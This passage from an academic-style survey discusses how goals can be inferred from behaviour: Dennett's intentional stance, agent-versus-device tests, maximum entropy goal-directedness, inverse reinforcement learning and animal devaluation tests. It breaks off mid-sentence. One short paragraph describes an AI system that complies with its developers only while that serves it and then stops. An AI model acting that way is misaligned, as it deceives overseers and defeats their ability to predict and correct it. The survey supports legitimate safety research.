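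Whether we need to assume goals to predict behaviour depends on who is predicting, according to an objection that Dennett credits to Robert Nozick. Martians with a perfect command of physics could predict every human movement particle by particle, without needing to attribute goals to humans. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real. When a broker orders 500 shares, countless other finger movements and words would have had the same effect on the market, and only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see what they have in common. According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Dennett later grounded such patterns in data compressibility, which means that the data can be described more briefly than by listing them in full.

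A complete physical description of an agent predicts its behaviour at least as well as any assumed goal, so the goal can only be a better explanation by being shorter. A useful test must therefore either penalise long explanations or compare the goal with a much weaker predictor than a complete physical description.

In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is an intentional system in the full sense, "whatever its innards". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they are intentional agents. Someone who only wants to predict what a system will do next does not need to settle whether it is one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, because when an agent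 books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But Levine also wants definitions of goals and beliefs that are precise enough for measurement, and Dennett's informal account does not provide them.

### A goal or a mechanical rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent picks actions because they serve some utility function. Given a record of behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

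P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, and D is their probability if it is a device. The formula assumes that the observer initially thinks both equally likely and allows no third possibility.

A and D are both weighted averages, A over possible goals and D over possible rules. Ideally, each goal or rule would have weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. A thermostat is then a borderline case, since "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. A falling stone is a device, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a clear case of an agent. It plays at a high level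 even without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas the goal "win at go" is very short.

The test therefore compares descriptions rather than mechanisms. A machine that reads good moves from a list would count as an agent if the list were long and the goal were simple.

Weighting by length has the same problem as Kosoy's measure, because a short planning program can turn any goal into a device. The agent hypothesis can therefore never beat the device hypothesis by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This may work, but the theory gives no reason to think that doubling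 is the right correction.

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Within each group, all actions are equally likely. The researchers don't need to know ε because they average over all its values from 0 to 1.

The direct route through the nine-cell room (up, up, right, right) shows how this works. Suppose reaching the object is the only candidate goal. Two of the four actions are best at each of the first two steps, and one is best at each of the last two. For a given ε, the probability of the route is (1 − ε)⁴/4, and the average over ε is 1/20. A device, in the version that Orseau and colleagues used, reacts to what is directly ahead and to its own last action. Before it has met a given combination of the two, all four responses are equally likely, and each of the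 four steps presents a new combination. The probability of the route is therefore (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, and the probability that the system is an agent is

(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/256) ≈ 0.93.

That is a high figure for four moves, especially since the rule "go straight on, and turn right at a wall" would have produced the same route. The device hypothesis does badly because its probability is spread over all possible rules, and four moves are too few to learn which one applies. The agent hypothesis includes only one goal and carries no penalty for the computation needed to work out the route. With four equally likely candidate goals instead of one, the figure could be as low as 0.76.

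### Trajectories in a grid with four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a larger grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter steered a triangle through the grid, and the calculation was used to judge whether the triangle looked like an agent or a device. Each balloon was a candidate goal. A device could react to six kinds of cell ahead and four possible last actions, which makes 24 combinations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules.

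The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of A and D. Lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the hypothesis made the behaviour about 2.7 times as probable.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
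| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Most of these results match what a person watching would probably say. The detour to the blue balloon is a particular success, because an efficiency score would give it only 36/66, or 0.55. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the detour and 940 to 1 for the straight run to the magenta balloon, probably because the detour contains many more moves towards a balloon that is hard to reach. The probability therefore measures how much evidence there is for an agent, not how well or how single-mindedly the agent pursues its goal.

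The result for the changing target depends on assuming that the agent can switch goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed a switch with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, because people often change their minds halfway. Without this allowance, the agent score is 92.14 instead of 30.30, and the device hypothesis scores better. The assumption is reasonable, and under it a switch adds little to the agent score, but an observer who believes in fixed goals would draw the opposite conclusion from the same trajectory.

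The wall-following result is less conclusive than it looks, because the four balloons were the only goals in the calculation. The test showed that none of those goals predicts wall-following. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reactive rule removes the temptation to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but the test did not compare that rule with the goal of avoiding walls.

The random walk shows what happens when both explanations are wrong. Giving each of the four actions a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The calculation still gives a device a probability of 0.92, against 0.08 for the alternative, because it considers only those two hypotheses. If pure chance were a third hypothesis, equally likely at the start, its final probability would be about 0.95.

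### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare predictions based on an assumed goal only with chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer predicts the agent's behaviour by assuming a particular utility function than by guessing uniformly.

To make predictions from a utility function, the observer also needs to know how competent the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that any policy can attain. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it, where randomness means entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. From this collection, they choose the policy that best predicts the agent's decisions:

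MEG(π) = max over π* of E [ Σ ( ln π*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the agent's policy, π* is a policy from the collection, d is a decision, s is what the agent observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E averages over what happens when the agent follows π.

For a single decision, the policies in the collection have the form

π*(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)),

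where U(d, s) is the expected utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β expresses competence. At 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the best option becomes ever more probable. With a negative β, the worse options are the more probable ones.

Consider a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and goes one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The policy that best predicts it also does so 80 per cent of the time, which requires e^β to be four times e^(−β), so β is ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

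0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A uniform guess has a log probability of ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1, so its log probability is 0 and MEG is 0.69.

A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, would score 0 on MEG. Its behaviour is completely predictable, but assuming that its goal is to get the cheese does not help to predict it, because the mouse goes towards the cheese only half the time.

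MEG does not separate agents from devices. A toy mouse wired to turn towards the smell of cheese would score the full 0.69, although the rule "turn towards the smell" predicts its behaviour just as well as any goal does. MEG meets only part of Dennett's requirement, because it tests whether a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, but not whether it predicts better than the other explanations an observer might have.

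### Properties of the score

Doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves MEG unchanged, as it should, since neither change affects how policies rank. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 would give different results when the utilities are scaled. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, it would give an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with +2 and −2, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the observer chose larger utilities.

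MEG is never negative. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and the highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. An agent with several equally good routes scores lower, because the goal does not predict which route it will take.

An agent also scores 0 for any goal that it can't influence. A cockerel that crows before every sunrise is not trying to make the sun rise. The sun rises under every policy, so the most random policy that achieves this result is to crow at random, and assuming the goal predicts the crowing no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse also scores 0 for the goal of reaching the black hole, because it ends up there whatever it does.

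When the observer does not know the utility function, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. For example, an observer who suspects that a recommendation system is influencing its users' preferences, but does not know in which direction, can consider every utility function that depends on those preferences. If the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions: one is higher when it gets the cheese, one is higher when it doesn't, and one is the same either way.

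MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate goals. Suppose an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. If the observer allows every utility function over tomorrow's state and over next week's, the agent's score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. The observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week, but a high score for tomorrow does not show whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

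### Measurements on a cliff

In a task with many steps, the observer works backwards from the last decision. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus a softened version of the best value available afterwards, which allows for future mistakes. The observer then raises β if the resulting policy earns less utility than the agent, lowers it if the policy earns more, and repeats until their utilities match. If the utility function is unknown, the observer adjusts it at the same time. If that function is a neural network, the search may stop before it finds the best one, so the result is only a lower bound.

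MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and must reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. With a probability of 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. Each step earns +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In the experiment with the growing goal region, they calculated MEG for optimal policies. In another, they replaced an increasing share of the optimal moves with random ones.

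| Policy | MEG, utility known | MEG, utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal region of length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As the goal region grows from one square to four, the known-utility score falls by half, though not steadily. The unknown-utility score hardly changes, because the search can select only the nearest goal squares. For the smallest region, the unknown-utility score is slightly lower than the known-utility score. If the class of functions included the true one, a complete search would have scored at least as high, so the search probably ended before finding the best function.

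Randomness has a surprisingly large effect. At ε = 0.1, the agent still takes the best action at least nine times out of ten, yet it scores 2.4, while the optimal policies score 16.8 or more. This is probably because, in MEG's collection of policies, a mistake that loses a lot of utility is much less probable than one that loses little. The agents in this experiment made mistakes at random, so they were as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move in the open. A high β would make those falls almost impossible, so the best-fitting β has to be low, and a low β predicts the good moves badly too. When the utility function was searched for rather than assumed, the score at ε = 0.1 was 26.1, perhaps because the search led to a function under which falls lose less utility.

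Orseau and colleagues' model, in which all bad actions are equally likely, would have suited these agents much better. It would be a worse fit for a chess player who often makes small errors but almost never gives away the queen. An agent that has a goal can therefore get a low score because the observer has the wrong model of its mistakes.

### What a high or low score can hide

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, 0.69, as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and a mouse that reliably avoids cheese may well have the goal of avoiding it. For anyone who wants to tell the two apart, they suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

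Total scores grow with the number of decisions. A mouse that faces the corridor ten times and goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 1.93, nearly three times as much as a mouse that faces it once and goes to the cheese. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. Dividing each score by its maximum would give 0.28 for the first mouse and 1 for the second, which is closer to what people usually mean by goal-directedness.

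The observer also chooses which variables the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the function can reward whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore not be very insightful. If the model edits files or sends messages, the observer could instead use the files or the replies to those messages as the variables. Leaving out a relevant variable can make the score too low. If an agent is trying to keep a door shut and the observer records only the temperature, the score may be close to 0.

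A score also applies only to the situations in which the agent acted. Two policies that differ only in the first move can end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after deliberately changing the surroundings might separate true goals from ones that coincide with them. This is related to earlier work that identifies agents by how they adapt to such changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematical bounds on what any observer can learn from past behaviour alone about an agent's behaviour in new surroundings, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

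Deception makes the problem worse. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system whose goals differ from its developers' may behave as they want for as long as that is useful to it. The developers' goal would then predict the system's behaviour very well until it stopped complying, which is when accurate prediction would matter most.

MEG takes a lot of computation, and calculating it requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop, using a grid of forty squares, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a large system.

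### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study what happens if an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer describes an imaginary world that the system supposedly believes it is in, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once in that world.

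By this standard, every system has some permissible goal, just as every policy is optimal for a constant reward. A stricter test, meant to exclude such cases, requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that every system without randomness passes this test too, because the observer can imagine a world in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. Systems with randomness all fail, because each of the fixed policies they mix would do equally well.

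McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*, because behaviour that is optimal for some goal has no feature that sets it apart from other behaviour. This is a real problem for a test that accepts any goal, but a less serious one for Orseau and colleagues, who either restrict the list of goals or penalise long ones. Either step counts against such contrived worlds. But the theorem shows that the test's ability to identify goal-directed behaviour then comes entirely from the restriction or the penalty, which the observer chooses.

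Their framework also shows that beliefs and goals depend closely on each other. Suppose someone needs one copy of a letter to arrive and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the first copy did. They should plan their next action entirely around the 10 per cent chance that it did not, since a second arrival would add nothing. An observer who knew only their actions might conclude that they believed the first copy was lost. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to an ideal agent as if the agent had learned at each step that it had not yet succeeded.

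When an agent has limited memory, its best policy can be to act randomly. In one puzzle, a driver passes two identical exits, only the second of which leads home, and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. Always turning off means taking the first exit and never turning off means missing both, so neither policy gets the driver home. Tossing a coin at each exit gives a 25 per cent chance of getting home, which is the best possible. A test that treats randomness as error would wrongly penalise this policy. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this puzzle, no attribution of beliefs that updates in the way described above fits the best policy.

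They acknowledge that their framework lacks a central part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which attributions are consistent with behaviour but not which are better. They suspect that limits on memory and computation will help to supply a criterion for choosing between attributions, because an agent with such limits can't be ideal for every goal an observer might invent.

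## When the same behaviour fits several goals

Even if an observer ignores contrived goals, several ordinary ones may fit everything an agent has done. Suppose an agent starts in the leftmost cell of a five-cell corridor, with a coin in the rightmost cell. It can step left, step right or stay, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The observer sees only its position. The agent takes four steps to the right and remains in the rightmost cell. It may be trying to get the coin or to reach that cell, or it may step right whatever happens.

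Repeating the run would not help, but two changes to the corridor do.

| Set-up | Coin seeker | Last-cell seeker | Right-stepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in the first cell, coin in the last | goes to the last cell | goes to the last cell | goes to the last cell |
| Start in the last cell, coin in the middle | goes left to the coin | stays | stays |
| Start in the second cell, coin in the last, wall on the right, side passage from the first cell to the last | steps left | steps left | stays |

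Moving the coin identifies the coin seeker, because only that agent leaves the last cell. Adding the wall and the side passage distinguishes the other two agents, because the only route to the last cell then begins with a step to the left.

The two changes separate only the candidates the observer has thought of. An agent that always crosses to the opposite end of the corridor would also go left from the last cell. To tell this agent from the coin seeker, the observer would have to check whether it stops at the coin.

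### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by searching for a reward that would explain given behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards fit a given policy, assuming that the policy is optimal.

Suppose the agent receives a reward R(s) for each step it spends in cell s, and that later rewards count for less. The value of a cell is then

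V(s) = R(s) + γR(s′) + γ²R(s″) + …,

where s′ and s″ are the next cells on the agent's route, and γ is a discount factor, here 0.9. A reward function fits if the agent always moves to a cell whose value is at least as high as that of any other cell it could have chosen, including the one it is in.

If the last cell has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the values from left to right are about 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10, so the agent's behaviour fits this reward. It also fits if the middle cell has any reward between −8.1 and 0.9. The middle cell may be almost as rewarding as the last one, or it may carry a large penalty that the agent incurs only because there is no other way through. A reward of 0 in every cell fits too, because it fits any behaviour.

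Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but the behaviour is no better evidence for that answer than for the others that fit.

More data of the same kind may not help either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that different rewards can remain compatible with an unlimited amount of data. For example, we cannot infer the reward for transitions that are impossible in the observed world from optimal behaviour, so watching an agent shut in the corridor does not show us what it would do if there were a door. Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity is harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the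 intended use. If the coin will always be in the last cell, we don't need to know whether the agent is after the coin or the cell.

Current systems still rely on assumptions to narrow down the possible explanations. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and current goal from its paths. The system can choose only among predefined goals, and it assumes that agents take roughly the shortest route. Even then, the beginning of a path fits several explanations, so the system also uses the agent's other paths.

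### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the agent in the corridor stops in the fourth cell, one step short of the coin. It may be pursuing the coin and have miscounted, or its goal may be to reach the fourth cell. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and errors. A pair fits the agent if p(R) is the observed policy. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

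The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, which here means the one with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work. Every pair that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, so its description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Three absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that:

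- a reward of 0 everywhere, with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

Sensible explanations can also be reversed, and the reversed version is almost no longer than the original. If an agent's behaviour fits wanting the coin and making certain mistakes, it also fits hating the coin and getting every decision exactly backwards.

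Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to separate the number's influence from the value they placed on the goods. This part of the argument is a conjecture, unlike the results about the absurd pairs. Its main support is that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine the answer.

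The problem is serious for Armstrong and Mindermann because they want machines to learn what people want and act on it, and a machine that got the reward backwards could do great harm. The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to predict the agent, because a reversed pair predicts the same action as the original in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so there is nothing left to predict.

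The distinction matters for prediction again if the agent's abilities change. A chess beginner who keeps walking into traps may want to win, or may want to lose pieces. After some lessons, a beginner who wants to win should fall into fewer traps, and one who wants to lose pieces should fall into more. This is a sensible test, but it assumes that lessons improve a player's planning without changing the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hold that observation cannot supply them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences and errors.

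### Rebuilding the surroundings

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of mistakes by assuming the agent always acts optimally. They ask how much an observer can learn by changing the agent's surroundings, as in the corridor.

Amin and Singh first set aside changes to the reward that never affect behaviour, such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, so they require a correct answer only for agents that prefer some states to others.

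An observer with complete control over how actions change the state can work out how much the agent values each state relative to the best and worst. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose one from each pair, then pairs up the winners, repeating this until only the best state is left. A similar procedure finds the worst. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1.

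One environment can offer many of these choices at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. For 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state and seven more to find the worst. Another seven determine all the other values to within 0.01, because each environment halves the remaining range of α.

Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied an observer who can only build walls in a maze. In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest route to a square x and often passes another square, y, on the way. The agent may value only x, or it may value both. If the observer builds walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, an agent that goes to y shows that it values y and gives some indication of how much.

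They tested the idea in simulated mazes of 100 cells, of which one had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated reward of any cell averaged more than 5, even for the best of their estimates. After 25 mazes, each chosen to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 randomly generated mazes, it averaged 0.97 at best. These figures come from trials in which the observer could see what the agent would do from every cell.

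These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in each new environment, which requires knowing how that environment works. Its reward function must stay the same and depend only on states from a fixed list. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. GPT-5's chess gives some support to this view, since its play collapsed on scattered boards when it used minimal reasoning. An agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar environment may therefore reflect incompetence rather than a different goal.

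The method also assumes that the agent has a goal. An agent that follows a fixed rule of always picking the "stay" action remains in whichever state of a pair it starts in, so the observer will conclude that it values both equally. If an agent reliably makes the worst choice for its own reward, the observer will infer the opposite of that reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

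In the corridor with the wall, a last-cell seeker that does not know about the side passage may stay where it is, just like the right-stepper. The observer can avoid this problem by first letting the agent walk through the passage. Finding out what an agent expects its actions to do is harder in more complicated surroundings.

Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on how an agent will behave in new conditions. These bounds assume that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts what its actions do in the training conditions.

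One example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment B cures all of them and treatment A cures half. Each treatment cures a third of the other patients. The AI must then treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

Among the 40 per cent who would have had that level anyway, B cures more patients than A by a margin equal to 20 per cent of all patients. For the other 60 per cent, the training data do not show how either treatment works once the drug has changed their blood pressure. B's overall advantage, as a share of all patients, can therefore be anything within

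0.2 ± 0.6,

which is between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data equally well. According to one, A would now cure 20 per cent of patients and B 80 per cent. According to the other, A would cure 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. An observer who knows that the AI wants to cure patients, and has seen everything it did in training, still cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

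The prediction improves if the new conditions were common in training. If 90 per cent of patients had already had that level of blood pressure, the uncertain part would be ±0.1, and an advantage for B of more than 0.1 among those patients would rule out A. Training in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out neither treatment if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how.

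Further doubts widen the range of B's possible advantage in the original example:

| What the observer can assume about the AI | Range of B's advantage |
|---|---|
| Correct model of the training conditions, known utility | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Slightly inaccurate model, known utility | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Correct model, own measure of health that agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is cured | −0.64 to 0.82 |
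| Correct model, own measure of health with no known relation to cures | −1 to 1 |

The last row covers every possible value, so past behaviour gives no information about what this AI will do. Someone observing a trained system may be in a similar position, because the system's goal may differ from the training objective in unknown ways. Treating the training objective as the goal may not help. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares this to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't particularly think about.

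Some of the AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in familiar conditions. One example is the belief that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes this, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that the AI knowingly treats people unfairly in this sense.

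### Can the measurement be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard base much of their case against objective measurement on variations of one example, a mouse in a grid with cheese. Some of these variations pose a bigger problem for objective measurement than others.

In one grid, there is no cheese for the mouse to get, so all policies are equally optimal, including random wandering. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0 for every policy because the mouse cannot influence whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

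The mouse does score 0 in a grid without cheese, but this is a problem only if a score of 0 means that the mouse has no goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues advise reading the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about who gets the cheese. Other behaviour may still be informative. For example, a mouse that doesn't know the cheese is missing may search for it by checking all nine cells of a small room in eight moves, which a random walker would rarely do.

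The black hole is a less clear case because the mouse's moves affect its route but not whether it falls in. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models the situation. If only falling in matters, the mouse scores 0. If utility also falls with each step the mouse takes before reaching the hole, a mouse that heads straight for it scores above 0. The two models express different goals (reaching the hole at some point and reaching it quickly), and only the second predicts a direct route. The score's dependence on the model is therefore no reason to think it arbitrary.

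Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can always add another condition, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just winning it. An experimenter can test many such differences, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese or offering cheese that the mouse can only eat later. By Amin and Singh's definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they lead to the same choices in every possible environment, so any real difference must change a choice in at least one environment. But no observer can test every condition. Amin and Singh's procedure ends only because someone has fixed the list of states in advance. If that list doesn't record what coins are made of, the procedure cannot reveal that an agent wants only gold ones. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on this choice of states.

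In the last case, two mice decide where to move at the same moment, although each is also supposed to observe the other's decision. This puts a loop in the causal diagram, and the standard single-agent calculation no longer works. The observer needs game theory, which requires further assumptions, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell.

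Some of this difficulty comes from the set-up. Two decisions made at the same moment cannot each be a response to the other. If the mice respond to each other's earlier moves, the loop disappears once the diagram has a separate entry for each moment. An experimenter can also test one mouse at a time with a mechanical partner whose rule is known, which then counts as part of the surroundings. This would show whether the mouse can smell the cheese. These tests may not predict how two mice behave when they adapt to each other, so the computational problem remains for systems of many agents. But a calculation can have an objective answer even if it requires too much computation to carry out.

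Rajcic and Søgaard claim that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is true, but it does not make the results a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on the reference point, yet everyone who uses the same one should get the same answer. Observers who agree on the three candidates in the corridor should likewise agree on what it means if the agent goes back to the coin and stops there. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their modelling assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

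They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without trying to define the agents' goals. Simulations can produce situations that a small grid cannot. But to measure persistence, an observer has to say what the agent keeps returning to, which means proposing a possible goal.

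## Changing the outcome or the surroundings: tests on reinforcement-learning agents

Psychologists test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome by changing the outcome, or how it depends on the animal's actions, and watching whether the behaviour changes. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call an action goal-directed if the animal chooses it for the outcome it expects, and habitual if a cue from earlier rewarded occasions triggers it, whatever the outcome is now worth.

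### Devaluation, contingency and detours

The standard test of this difference is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used on rats in 1981. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a goal-directed rat should stop pressing because it no longer wants the food. A habitual rat should keep pressing because nothing has made pressing itself less attractive.

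The lever must deliver nothing during the test. If pressing still produced food, the rat could learn by tasting it that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that the food is no longer good. A sated rat may also be less active in general, so a careful experimenter adds a second lever for a different food as a comparison.

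*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that animals typically lose interest after devaluation, but that extensively trained ones often keep responding. Long practice produces habits less reliably in people. Schulz and Scheuber describe five attempts to create habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining, all of which failed.

Responding for a worthless outcome also has more than one explanation. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they had learned were worthless. But the patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Someone who doesn't know which outcome a button produces has no reason to stop pressing it when that outcome loses its value, so the test needs a separate check of that knowledge.

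Contingency degradation keeps the food's value the same but breaks the link between pressing and food. The experimenter delivers food just as often when the rat does nothing, so pressing no longer earns the rat any extra food, and a goal-directed rat should press less. But the rat has to experience the new arrangement to notice it, so this test allows the relearning that the devaluation test excludes.

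The psychologist Edward Tolman changed the route instead. In the best-known version of his experiment, three paths of different lengths led to food, and the short and middle paths shared their last stretch. Once the rats had learned to prefer the shorter paths, he blocked the shared stretch. After running into the block and turning back, most rats skipped the middle path, their usual second choice, and went straight to the longest, the only one still open. This suggests that they knew how the paths connected and were not just trying them in order of preference.

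A detour test can reveal a limitation that devaluation misses. Suppose an animal doesn't think ahead step by step, but has learned from experience how often each place tends to follow each other place. It could then value a place s as

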